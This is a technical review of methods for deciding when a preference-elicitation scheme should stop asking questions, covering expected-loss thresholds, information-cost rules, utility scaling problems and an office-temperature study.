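These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. An earlier method for the same decision needed many more to reach a loss similar to the one under the looser threshold, and it gave no guarantee about the loss.

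The largest losses are less reassuring, because a loss of 0.28 is as bad as a 28-percentage-point higher chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. The threshold can't prevent such a loss, because it limits the average loss over all the utility functions the woman might have, not the loss under her actual one. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 reduced the largest loss by more than two thirds, but required roughly four or five more questions on average.

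The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, and both gradually approached zero with more questions. Chajewska and colleagues conclude that the rule is safe, meaning it doesn't stop too early. This is good evidence that, for women like those in the database, the scheme's errors tended to lead to extra questions instead of worse recommendations. The likely reason is that the prior was very broad, so the scheme started with more uncertainty than necessary.

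A narrower or mismatched prior could cause the opposite error. Under the prior that 90% of thermostat users are cool types, the initial expected loss is 0.075, already below a threshold of 0.1, so the scheme would stop before the first question. If warm users were more common than this prior implies, the predicted loss would be too low on average.

The test also treated the recorded utility functions as the truth, despite the known problems with asking people for their utilities. It therefore shows how well the scheme could recover the recorded preferences, but not whether the women would have been happier with its recommendations.

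Later questions were harder because the gambles were closer to the point at which the woman would have been indifferent. The probability in the first gamble was on average 0.41 away from that point, compared with 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third. A threshold rule ignores this extra effort, but a rule that weighs the effort of answering against the expected benefit could take it into account. Chajewska and colleagues suggest counting difficult questions as more effort, and a second question in a row about the same outcome as less, since the person already has that outcome in mind.

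### Stopping when information costs too much

Bıyık and colleagues gave their robots a cost-based rule that uses information gain in place of value of information. A robot stops when

$$\max_q\,\bigl[IG(q) - c(q)\bigr] < 0,$$

which means that no question provides enough information to justify its cost. The rule looks only one question ahead, but they present a proof that it is optimal.

The proof relies on a difference between the two scores. Two questions can be worth more together than separately if both answers are needed to change a decision. Information doesn't add up in this way, as long as the person's answers are independent once their utility function is known. A later answer then partly repeats what earlier answers have revealed, so for any list of $k$ questions fixed in advance,

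$$IG(q_1, \ldots, q_k) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} IG(q_i).$$

If every question costs more than the information it provides, the whole list does too.

However, an adaptive scheme can decide what to ask after each answer instead of fixing its list in advance. In the thermostat example, suppose users answer truthfully and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.93 bits. The best first question, "21 or 23?", provides only 0.918 bits, so the rule stops without asking anything. But a scheme could ask "21 or 23?" and continue with "23 or 25?" only if the answer is "23". This plan always identifies the user's type, which provides 1.585 bits, and its expected penalty is $0.93 \times \tfrac{5}{3} = 1.55$ bits, so it is slightly better than asking nothing.

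The argument fails because the follow-up question becomes more informative after the answer "23", when it provides a full bit, and the scheme can skip it after "21", when it would provide nothing. The difference is small here but can be larger if an unlikely first answer leads to several very informative questions. Bıyık and colleagues still repeat the stopping theorem and its proof in the later paper where they withdrew their claim about question sequences. The proof is sound for lists of questions fixed in advance, but not for every adaptive plan.

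Even within those limits, the rule is optimal only for balancing the information gained against the burden of asking. If each question had to yield more than 0.9 bits to justify that burden, a host ordering a dish for a guest would ask the useless "liver or tripe?" (1 bit) and then stop without asking the useful "pizza or curry?" (0.72 bits).

The cost also has to be in bits, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set it using simulated users. Their cost function was a constant $\epsilon$ plus an adjustment that made a question cheaper if its two options differed mainly in one feature, because such questions may be easier to interpret. They chose $\epsilon$ as follows:

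1. They simulated 100 random users and tracked how closely the learned weights matched each user's true weights.
2. For each user, they found the first point at which this match had stayed within a range of 0.02 for three questions in a row.
3. They calculated the $\epsilon$ that would make the best question at that point worth exactly its cost.
4. They averaged these values over the 100 users.

They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users. In all four robot tasks, it stopped close to the point where total information gained minus total cost was highest. A version with the same cost for every question gave similar results.

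These results show that a cost tuned on one group of simulated users works for another group drawn in the same way, but not that the robots stopped at the right time for a person, because the cost never measured anyone's time or patience. In effect, Bıyık and colleagues chose the cost that would make the robots stop when learning had levelled off. They needed the users' true weights to find that point, and those are known only in a simulation. They also didn't test the stopping rule on people, since every participant in their user study answered a fixed number of questions.

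### Weighing questions against the outcome of a negotiation

*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) applies value of information, with one-step look-ahead, to software that negotiates for someone. In its example, an energy management system trades with the neighbours for a user called Alice. Questions about what she wants are a nuisance to her, so the system asks one only if it expects the answer to improve the final deal by enough to outweigh the nuisance.

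The value of a question is harder to calculate here because the software doesn't choose the deal alone. It makes a series of offers, and the other side may reject any of them. If $\alpha_i$ is the probability that the other side accepts offer $x_i$, a plan to make offers $x_1, \ldots, x_D$ in that order has an expected utility of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i\,E[u(x_i)] \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j).$$

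The product is the probability that the other side has rejected all the earlier offers. Baarslag and Kaisers show that the software can find the best plan by repeatedly adding the offer that most improves it, keeping the offers in order of expected utility. The software does this for the current posterior and for the posterior after each possible answer, and compares the resulting plans.

Suppose Alice's software can offer a neighbour part of her battery capacity now, or some energy in 15 minutes. The battery deal has a known utility $u_b$ below 0.75. The utility of the later deal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Its average is 0.75, which is higher than $u_b$, so the software would offer the later deal first. The only question the software can ask is whether Alice's utility for the later deal is above 0.75.

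If she says yes, the order stays the same. If she says no, the average for the later deal falls to 0.625. This changes the order only if $u_b$ is above 0.625, and in that case the question is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_b - 0.625)\,\alpha_b\,\alpha_e,$$

where $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_e$ are the probabilities that the neighbour would accept the battery deal and the later energy deal. The factor of one half is the chance that Alice says no. Both acceptance probabilities appear because the order matters only if the neighbour would accept either deal.

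With $u_b = 0.7$ and a 50% chance that the neighbour accepts each deal, the question is worth 0.009. If the neighbour were certain to accept either deal, the question would be worth 0.038. Alice's software should therefore ask fewer questions when it expects more rejections, even though it is just as uncertain about what she wants.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three simulated negotiations from a 2012 competition, with up to ten offers in each. The software began with no information about the user's utilities and could choose from 258 questions, each about whether a particular deal's utility was above some number. The simulated user always answered truthfully. After each answer, the software applied the one-step rule again, so it could ask many questions in total.

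They compared the one-step rule with asking nothing and with asking a fixed number of questions, each chosen so that its two answers were as close to equally likely as possible. When answers are truthful, choosing questions this way is the same as choosing them by information gain. The one-step rule had a higher average result than the fixed-number strategies at every cost they tried. It also did significantly better than asking nothing as long as a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. As the cost rose, the rule asked fewer questions, and eventually none.

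Part of this advantage came from being able to stop. A strategy that always asks the same number of questions will do badly when questions are costly, however well it chooses them. The experiment therefore supports weighing each question's benefit against its cost, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from stopping at a better time and how much from asking better questions.

It also doesn't show how much the software lost by looking only one question ahead, because none of the strategies planned further. Baarslag and Kaisers argue that longer plans would take too much computation and could soon be out of date, since the other side's responses keep changing what the software should do. With 258 questions, there are more than 66,000 ordered pairs. The one-step rule may also suit negotiation better than it suits the thermostat. In negotiation, a single answer can be useful if it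 changes the order of any two offers in a list of ten, but the thermostat scheme makes only one choice, which a single answer often leaves unchanged.

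## Why is the expected loss so hard to put a number on?

The thermostat's expected loss of 0.267 came from a table of invented utilities. With a real person, a scheme has to infer the utilities from the answers, and an ideal Bayesian also has to weigh the expected loss against the burden of the next question. Setting a threshold for the loss or weighing it against that burden requires a unit, and comparisons alone can't supply one.

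### Utility has no natural unit

For any positive number $a$ and any number $b$, the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function

$$v(x) = a\,u(x) + b$$

describes the same preferences as $u$. A loss is the difference between two utilities, so the constant $b$ cancels, but the factor $a$ stays and multiplies the expected loss.

If we multiply every utility in the thermostat example by ten, all three types of user make the same choices, but the initial expected loss rises from 0.267 to 2.67. With a threshold of 0.25, the scheme originally stopped after one question. Now it asks a second question if the user says "23", because the expected loss at that point has risen from 0.2 to 2.

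This is easy to correct if we also multiply the threshold, or the penalty for asking a question, by ten. A harder problem is that each possible utility function could be multiplied by a different factor. Suppose we multiply only the warm type's utilities by ten. Warm users still make the same choices, but the average utility over the three types is now 3.5 for 25 degrees and 2.53 for 23 degrees, so the scheme would start by recommending 25. The recommendation depends on how strongly we assume each type cares, and users' choices between settings or lotteries can't confirm that assumption.

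The usual remedy is anchoring, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Boutilier gives the formula

$$u^*(x) = \frac{u(x) - u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}.$$

A loss then has a definite meaning for that person, as a higher chance of getting their worst option instead of their best.

But anchoring also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. In the thermostat table, utilities run from 0 to 1 for the cool and warm types but only from 0.5 to 1 for the middle type, who minds a wrong setting less. Anchoring changes the middle type's utilities from 0.5, 1 and 0.5 to 0, 1 and 0. In the original example, the scheme switched its recommendation from 23 to 21 degrees if the user answered "21" to "21 or 25?". With anchored utilities, it stays at 23 after the same answer, because the expected utility is 0.733 for 23 and 0.667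 for 21.

The anchored scale also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth option, turning the heating off in winter, which is as far below each user's worst setting as that setting is below their best. Turning the heating off now has a utility of 0, and every difference between the other options is half as large. The initial expected loss falls from 0.267 to 0.133, so a scheme with a threshold of 0.25 now stops without asking anything, even though it would never recommend the new option.

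Similarly, the amount of harm that Chajewska and colleagues' threshold of 0.02 for prenatal testing allows depends on how bad the worst of the model's 108 outcomes is.

### Careless or indifferent?

In the probit model, the probability of an answer depends only on the utility difference divided by the noise $\sigma$, so comparisons measure utility differences in multiples of $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ is a poor unit for the loss, because it varies from person to person and comparisons can't measure it separately.

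Suppose that we could somehow put two people's utilities on a common scale. The first has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the three thermostat settings but answers erratically, with $\sigma = 2$. The second has utilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0, so they don't much mind which setting they get, and $\sigma = 0.5$. By the probit formula, the probability of answering "21" to "21 or 25?" is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2} \times 2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{2} \times 0.5}\right) = 0.64$$

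for both of them. They also match on every other comparison, so no number of comparisons could tell them apart. Yet setting the thermostat to 25 degrees costs the first person four times as much utility.

Researchers deal with this by convention. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, set the noise to 1 in most of their examples. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* instead anchors the utilities at 0 and 1 and estimates the noise. Li and Xu point out that the noise estimate is then meaningful only relative to the anchors.

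The choice of convention can decide when a scheme stops. Suppose earlier sessions show that cool and warm users pick the better of 21 and 25 degrees 64% of the time. If the scheme fixes $\sigma$ at 0.5, this rate implies that all the utility differences are small, and the initial expected loss is 0.067. That is below a threshold of 0.1, so the scheme asks no questions. If the scheme anchors the utilities instead, the same rate implies that $\sigma$ is 2, and the initial expected loss is 0.267. Each answer is so unreliable that it barely reduces the expected loss, so the scheme may ask many questions before it stops.

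The same problem occurs in published research. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt used data from two choice experiments to show that reported estimates can change with arbitrary decisions about normalization.

Asking the same question twice doesn't help either. According to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, people make the same choice about 75–85% of the time when offered the same risky options again. If all the questions were equally hard and the repeated answers independent, people would be picking the option they prefer about 85–92% of the time. In the probit model, this means the utility difference is 1.5 to 2 times $\sigma$, but we can't tell whether the difference and the noise are both large or both small.

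*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) finds the same difficulty in a different theory, where people make mistakes because attention is costly. Choices reveal only the ratio of utility to the cost of attention. The paper lists four ways to fix the scale: set one utility coefficient, set the cost of attention, express utility in known monetary units, or bring in outside information. The first two are conventions, like setting $\sigma$ to 1, so only the last two could show whether someone is careless or indifferent.

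### Measuring the loss in money

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of what comparisons miss. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important because people choose them equally often.

They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one AI-written answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. Participants reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than picking the better answer.

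One experiment tested whether the amounts contained useful information. Participants judged pairs of answers to three prompts, both by choosing one and by naming an amount. They then said which of two language models they preferred overall, when the models differed only on those three prompts. A method that used the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the method that used the amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time, and the other method 33%.

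This is good evidence that people can express how much an improvement matters to them. Turning the amounts into utilities also requires assuming that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, an assumption Whitfill and Slocum state openly. The payments were also hypothetical. To make people comparable, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care, just as anchoring does.

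How a question is asked can also change the amount. Boutilier describes an experiment in which randomly chosen people received a coffee mug and named the price they would sell it for, while others named the price they would pay for one. The median seller wanted $5.79 and the median buyer offered $2.25. If a scheme kept asking questions as long as the expected loss was above $4, the loss of a mug would justify another question for a typical seller but not for a typical buyer.

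Money works better when the decision already involves prices. Boutilier's slides include a buyer who uses software to divide contracts among suppliers. The cheapest plan costs $57,500, but the buyer thinks it gives one supplier too much business. A plan that gives this supplier less costs $62,000. If the buyer accepts it, we learn that the change is worth at least $4,500 to them without asking them to name a figure. Few personal decisions come with prices like these. Awalgaonkar and colleagues, for example, considered the loss from an uncomfortable office hard to measure objectively.

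### What does a question cost?

Even if we can measure the loss, we have to express the burden of a question in the same unit before we can subtract one from the other. Researchers usually just choose a number for the burden.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model ask a question only if the question's value was greater than a fixed cost. In their guessing games, identifying the right animal was worth 1 and the right disease 10. They varied the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.20, so a correct diagnosis was worth 1,000 questions at the lowest cost and 50 at the highest. Somebody has to choose the cost and the rewards, and those choices determine when the questions stop, although they describe the method as free of parameters because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold. They acknowledge that modelling the mental effort of answering is a major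 open problem.

Time is another possible unit. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider several AI agents that work for one person, and add up four kinds of cost:

$$hA + \sum_i \bigl(w_i T_i + s_i S_i + k_i Q_i\bigr).$$

Here $A$ is the total number of questions the person answers. For each task $i$, $T_i$ is the time until it is finished, $S_i$ is the number of times its agent searches for the missing information, and $Q_i$ is the number of questions the agent submits. The lower-case letters are the weights on these quantities. Interrupting the person ($k_i$) and taking up their time with an answer ($h$) have separate weights, so if an agent finds the information and withdraws its question before the person answers, only the interruption counts.

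Dividing everything by the delay weight $w_i$ converts it into time. If a period of delay has weight 1, an interruption 2 and an answer 1, a question has to save more than three periods to be worth asking. For a task half as urgent, it has to save more than six. The model takes these weights as given. It also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, so it doesn't include a conversion from bad recommendations to minutes of delay, which an elicitation scheme needs.

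A scheme could ask the person how many minutes they would spend to get their favourite option instead of the second best, but this is as hypothetical as asking what they would pay. The right penalty for asking a question also changes with the circumstances. Wang and colleagues prove that the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, because answering one delays the others. A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for these delays.

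### Can bits and utility share a scale?

Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, compares different kinds of benefit without first converting them into one unit. QUIVER is a program that looks for a design when several goals conflict and it doesn't know how important each one is to the user. At each step it can do one of three things:

- It can test a new design, at a cost of 5.
- It can ask the user to compare two designs, at a cost of 1.
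- It can ask how much one attribute would have to change to make two designs equally good, at a cost of 1.15.

QUIVER takes the action with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost. For a question, the improvement is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over the user's weights. For a test, it is how much the new design's expected utility exceeds that of the best design so far.

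Burnat argues that the two are comparable because both stand in for the same goal, a better recommendation. But sharing a goal doesn't determine how much utility a bit of entropy is worth. Suppose a test is expected to raise utility by 0.6, which is 0.12 per unit of cost, and a comparison is expected to reduce entropy by 0.15 bits. The program asks for the comparison. If we measure entropy in nats, which use natural instead of base-2 logarithms, the same comparison scores 0.104 and the program runs the test. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would also make it run the test, though neither change affects what the user wants or what the program knows.

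The rule is much easier to defend when it chooses between the two kinds of question. Both reduce entropy, so the units cancel, and the program asks for an adjustment only if it provides at least 15% more information than a comparison. That threshold also has some basis in evidence, since it comes from a study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons.

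Burnat tested QUIVER on four standard problems with simulated users. Every method did well on two of them. On the hardest, QUIVER's final recommendation had an average loss of 2.82, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for the alternatives. But each method had only five runs, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The versions limited to one kind of question also picked their pairs at random, while QUIVER picked pairs on which the plausible users disagreed most. Its advantage may have come from these better questions rather than from the way it ranked different actions.

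In another experiment, each adjustment made the next one use more of the budget, to represent fatigue. At the highest fatigue level, the number of questions fell from 159 to 70 and the average loss rose from zero to 0.14. This shows that QUIVER responds to how much of the budget adjustments use, but it has no rule for stopping early and always continues until it has used its whole budget of 500.

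### When nobody knows the decision yet

A loss comes from choosing the wrong option, so it depends on which options will be available. Suppose a scheme has asked no questions and the three types of thermostat user are equally likely. If the building can provide only 21 or 23 degrees, the best recommendation is 23 and the expected loss is 0.133. If it can provide only 21 or 25, the expected loss is 0.333 for either recommendation, even though the information about the user is the same.

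Boutilier describes an early method for prenatal testing that takes this into account. It groups women whose utility functions call for roughly the same strategy and measures the loss from treating one woman like another, given a particular medical history. Two women with different utility functions might lose nothing by sharing a strategy if they have one medical history, but lose a lot if they have another. Only four of the 18 possible strategies were useful for the women in the database, so many differences in their utility functions didn't change the decision.

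If a scheme doesn't know what the decision will be, it could average the expected loss over the decisions that might come up:

$$L = \sum_d P(d)\,L_d.$$

Calculating the expected loss requires a probability for each decision $d$, and all the losses $L_d$ have to be on the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons within each situation can't provide that scale. For example, suppose one language model is better at medical questions and another is better at style. Two people could agree on which response to every prompt is better, but prefer different models because one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. Their comparisons would be identical, so whichever model an algorithm picks from them would be wrong for one of the two people.

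A scheme could also try to learn the person's preferences about everything, but it would then do worse on any one decision. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated choices among 15 options. After 30 comparisons at the highest noise level, a method designed to produce accurate estimates of every option's value found the best option in 48% of runs. Their method, ALEC, which concentrates on the current leader and its closest rivals, found it in 56%.

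### A tolerance of 5%

ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons) avoids utility units by measuring loss relative to the best option. The user specifies how far below it a recommendation may fall, for example 5%.

A percentage loss stays the same if we multiply every utility by ten, but it changes if we add a constant. Suppose a user who prefers a cool room gets 23 degrees instead of 21, and so has a utility of 0.6 instead of 1. That is a loss of 40%. If we add 1 to all the utilities, which leaves the preferences the same, the loss becomes 20%. A percentage loss therefore only makes sense on a scale such as weight, which has a meaningful zero, and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility doesn't have one.

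ALEC gets its scale from the questions, which ask how many times better one option is than another. The answers determine a priority for each option, and an option with twice the priority is twice as good. This makes the 5% well defined, but only if people can give meaningful answers to these questions. And a 5% lower priority doesn't necessarily mean a 5% lower expected utility.

The procedure for $n$ options has four steps:

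1. Ask $n$ opening comparisons that link all the options, directly or indirectly.
2. Estimate the priorities by fitting the logarithms of the answers, and rank the options.
3. Stop if the bound below is at most 10%, or if the person has answered $2n$ extra comparisons.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option that it hasn't yet faced, and go back to step 2. If the leader has faced every option, do the same for the option in second place, and so on.

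The bound limits the probability that the leader's true priority is more than 5% below the best. Let $\hat{g}_j$ be the estimated difference in log-priority between the leader and option $j$, and let $e_j$ be its standard error. Then

$$\beta = \sum_j F_\nu\!\left(-\frac{\hat{g}_j + 0.051}{e_j}\right),$$

where $F_\nu$ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and 0.051 is $-\ln 0.95$. Each term is the posterior probability that the leader falls more than 5% short of option $j$. Adding the terms may count some of the risk twice, so the true probability can be lower than $\beta$ but not higher, provided the model is right. The bound still holds when earlier answers determine the questions, because it is a statement about the posterior.

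Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the idea with a published set of judgements about seven drinks, this time with no tolerance for loss. After six comparisons, the bound on the probability of choosing the wrong drink was 35%. Two more answers reduced it to 5%, so the scheme would stop and choose water after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

They tested the version with a 5% tolerance on simulated users, with 1,000 runs for each row of the table. The noise is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of an answer.

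| Options | Noise | Average extra comparisons | Runs stopped by the bound | Of these, runs with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 of 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 of 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 of 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 of 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 of 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 of 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

The stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of the permitted extra comparisons, or 8–24% if we include the opening ones. When the bound ended the questioning, the loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of runs, just within the nominal 10%. But between 30% and 72% of runs used up the query budget without meeting the bound, so their recommendations came without the promised assurance. ALEC therefore reports whether the bound or the budget ended the questioning.

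Asking a fixed number of questions is simpler and also gives much of the benefit. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared ALEC's stopping rule with a fixed number of questions that was at least as large as the average number the rule asked. With the recommended settings, the stopping rule found the best option significantly more often in only one of six cases, and the fixed number never did significantly better.

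### When the model is wrong

A scheme calculates its expected loss from its own model of the person, so a mistake in the model can make a poor recommendation look safe. Suppose a thermostat scheme uses a model in which users always answer truthfully, but their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\tau = 0.5$. If the user answers "21" to "21 or 23?", the scheme assigns probability 1 to the cool type, recommends 21 degrees and reports an expected loss of zero. With the right response model, there is a 23% chance that the user is the middle type and a 19% chance that they are the warm type. The expected loss is 0.31, slightly more than before the question.

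ALEC is vulnerable to the same error. It starts with a guess, $\sigma_0$, of how noisy the person's answers are, and corrects it as the answers agree or conflict with one another. After the opening comparisons, its estimate of the noise variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{2\sigma_0^2 + RSS}{3},$$

where $RSS$ is the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the fitted priorities. The guess therefore has twice the weight of the data at first, and the scheme could stop before many more answers come in.

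In the results above, the guessed noise $\sigma_0$ was 0.6, above the true noise in every simulation. With a guess of 0.3, ALEC stopped earlier. When the true noise was 0.5, the share of bound-stopped runs with a loss above 5% then rose to more than 17%, although the nominal limit was still 10%. A cautious guess helps but requires more questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend 0.6 as a prudent value but say it isn't a guarantee. Real people could be noisier than their simulated users, or become less careful as they tire.

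Language models make this problem harder because their probabilities don't come from an explicit response model that anyone can check. Dong and colleagues found that these probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. In one set of tests, their rule did better than the best tuned alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05 or less. When the penalty was 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, a rule that looks one question ahead can't do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model's probabilities probably overstated how much the questions would help.

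The response model can also have the wrong shape. Whitfill and Slocum argue that under Bradley-Terry, the amounts people would pay should follow a logistic distribution. The actual amounts clustered more closely around the centre and had thinner tails. In predicting amounts for new pairs of answers, a model trained on amounts had a 56% lower mean squared error than one that used Bradley-Terry to infer strength of preference from choices.

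A worst-case guarantee would depend less on the model. Suppose an option has beaten every other option in a direct comparison. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that it would still come first after all the remaining comparisons if it won by wide enough margins and the person's answers are consistent enough. These conditions are strict. With 11 options, even one that the person rates nine times as good as every rival qualifies only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. In the simulations with 11 or 15 options, at most 0.2% of the options that had beaten every other qualified, although at least 83% of them would have come first. The guarantee also depends on how consistent the full set of answers would be, which can't be measured without asking every question.

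## How did a study of office temperature decide when to stop?

Awalgaonkar and colleagues wanted to find an office worker's favourite temperature with as few questions as possible. They write that ideally a scheme would stop when the expected loss fell below a threshold. Because they had no objective way to measure that loss, they stopped when the query score, the temperature and the person's answers all seemed to have settled. Their paper reports every temperature, answer and score, so we can check how these rules worked for each person.

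Each question takes seconds to answer, but the person first has to sit in the new temperature for half an hour. Ten questions therefore take about five hours, and the person is uncomfortable for some of that time.

### A utility curve with one peak

The scheme considers 17 temperatures, from 20 to 28 degrees in half-degree steps, and treats the person's utility as a smooth curve over this range. Its prior starts from a Gaussian process in which the covariance between the utilities at temperatures $x$ and $x'$ is

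$$k(x, x') = \nu \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\nu$ controls how far the curve rises and falls, and $\rho$ controls how quickly. If $\rho$ is 1 degree, the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those of temperatures three degrees apart are almost uncorrelated. The scheme gives both numbers broad priors and updates them along with the curve.

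An ordinary Gaussian process allows curves with several peaks. To discourage these, the model adds a second function, $g$, that can only fall as the temperature rises, so $g$ crosses zero at most once. The utility curve should rise where $g$ is positive and fall where $g$ is negative, so the favourite temperature is at the crossing point.

The model applies these conditions only at the 17 temperatures, and it links the two functions only loosely. It weights a rising curve over a falling one by 98 to 2 where $g$ is 2, but only by 69 to 31 where $g$ is 0.5, so the constraint is weakest near the peak.

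Assuming that utility has a single peak makes one answer informative about temperatures the person hasn't tried. Someone who wants a warmer room at 21 degrees would almost certainly want one at 20 too, and someone who wants a cooler room at 26 would want one at 28. After these two answers, the person's favourite temperature is probably between 21 and 26. The assumption also keeps the scheme from wasting questions on extreme temperatures, a common fault in Bayesian optimization.

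The posterior is too complicated to calculate exactly, so the software draws 3,000 samples from it using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. Each sample is a curve whose peak is a possible favourite temperature.

### Choosing the next temperature

The scheme scores each query by expected utility improvement (EUI), a version of expected improvement for utilities that nobody can observe directly. It calculates EUI separately for each sampled curve and averages the results. The calculation uses the usual formula for expected improvement, with the highest estimated utility among the temperatures already tried as the best so far.

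The paper prints this formula with one sign reversed, which would raise a temperature's score for being worse than the best so far. This contradicts the paper's definition of improvement, so it is probably a misprint. The scheme tries the highest-scoring temperature within 3 degrees of the current one.

EUI can be low while the best temperature is still uncertain. Suppose the scheme has tried 21 and 23 degrees on the three-setting thermostat, and the user is equally likely to be the cool type or the middle type. Each type's favourite is one of those two settings, so 25 degrees can't be an improvement and its EUI is zero. But it is still unclear which of the two this user prefers, so recommending 23 has an expected loss of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

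EUI also has the same units as the expected loss. The model fixes the noise in the answers and lets $\nu$ set the scale of the utilities, so a threshold for EUI is as hard to interpret as a threshold for the loss.

### Tests on simulated office workers

Awalgaonkar and colleagues first tried the scheme on three simulated workers whose favourite temperatures were 25, 23.34 and 22.1 degrees. Each run started at 21 degrees and lasted ten queries. The scheme settled on 25, 23.5 and 22 degrees, the closest half-degree settings. They report that it found these after six, six and five queries. It also got close to the favourite temperatures within ten queries when it started at 24 or 27 degrees, and it needed fewer queries than choosing temperatures at random.

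Random choice is easy to beat, though. The study didn't compare its method with the simpler one of repeatedly halving the range, which finds the best of 17 settings in at most five queries if the answers contain no mistakes.

The simulated workers made no mistakes. The paper describes their answers as random draws from the response model, but all 30 printed answers match the direction of the slope. For example, the second worker asked for a warmer room all three times at 23 degrees and a cooler one all six times at 23.5, although both temperatures are close to the favourite. The tests therefore show little about how the scheme copes with unreliable answers.

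The results do support combining a single-peak model with well-chosen questions. After five chosen queries, the model correctly predicted whether a worker would want a warmer or cooler room 97–100% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method, scored 75–100% on the same data. After five random queries, both methods were right only about 70% of the time on average. Awalgaonkar and colleagues caution that the simulated utilities all had a single peak, which favoured their model.

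### The stopping rules

For the experiment with real people, the scheme would stop as soon as one of these conditions held:

1. EUI had been below 0.01 for three queries in a row, the temperature had settled, and the person had answered "satisfied" twice running.
2. The "EUI ratio" had been below 1 for two queries in a row, the temperature had settled, and the person had answered "satisfied" twice running.
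3. The person had answered ten queries.

The paper also describes stopping when the 95% credible interval for the favourite temperature is less than 1 degree wide, but this criterion doesn't appear among the three rules for the experiment.

The second rule at first seems the wrong way round. The EUI ratio is the previous score divided by the current one, so a ratio below 1 means the expected improvement has risen. The rule may still make sense, because if the score has stopped falling, further questions aren't helping. But if the score were fluctuating randomly around a constant level, any three consecutive values would rise one time in six. The two "satisfied" answers are therefore much stronger evidence than the ratio.

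The EUI scores fluctuate a lot. The first simulated worker and the first real participant both began by asking for a warmer room at 21 degrees and again at 23.5. The same answers should produce the same EUI, apart from sampling error, but it was 0.285 for the simulated worker and 0.012 for the participant. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Every printed score in the nine runs is either at least 0.196 or at most 0.016. The threshold of 0.01 mostly detects a sudden drop from the higher group to the lower one, and some of these drops may come from the sampling rather than from the person's answers.

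The study's software probably calculated EUI somewhat differently from the formulas in the paper. By the printed definition, a temperature's EUI should be zero once the person has tried it, because a temperature can't improve on itself. Yet the scheme sometimes returned to a temperature it had already tried while the printed EUI was above 0.2.

### Six people in three offices

The experiment took place over 23 days in October 2018, in three identical private offices in West Lafayette, Indiana. The participants were three men and three women aged 20 to 35 who didn't know about the research. They did their usual work between 9 am and 4 pm, wore their usual clothes and couldn't change the thermostat. The researchers kept the blinds and light levels constant so that changes in lighting wouldn't affect the answers.

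Each morning began at the lowest temperature the building could reach that day. After half an hour, the participant filled in a short online questionnaire, and the scheme chose the next temperature.

The last column of the table was calculated for this report by applying the paper's rules to its published answers and scores. The temperature counts as settled if it was the same in the last two queries.

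| Participant | Estimated favourite (°C) | 95% credible interval (°C) | Width (°C) | Queries reported | When the run first met a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 23.4–24.7 | 1.3 | 5 | Query 6, low EUI |
| 2 | 22.5 | 21.9–23.1 | 1.2 | 6 | Query 7, low EUI |
| 3 | 23.1 | 22.0–24.0 | 2.0 | 7 | Query 8, EUI ratio |
| 4 | 23.3 | 22.6–24.0 | 1.4 | 8 | Query 9, low EUI |
| 5 | 22.3 | 20.2–23.4 | 3.2 | 10 | Query 10, EUI ratio |
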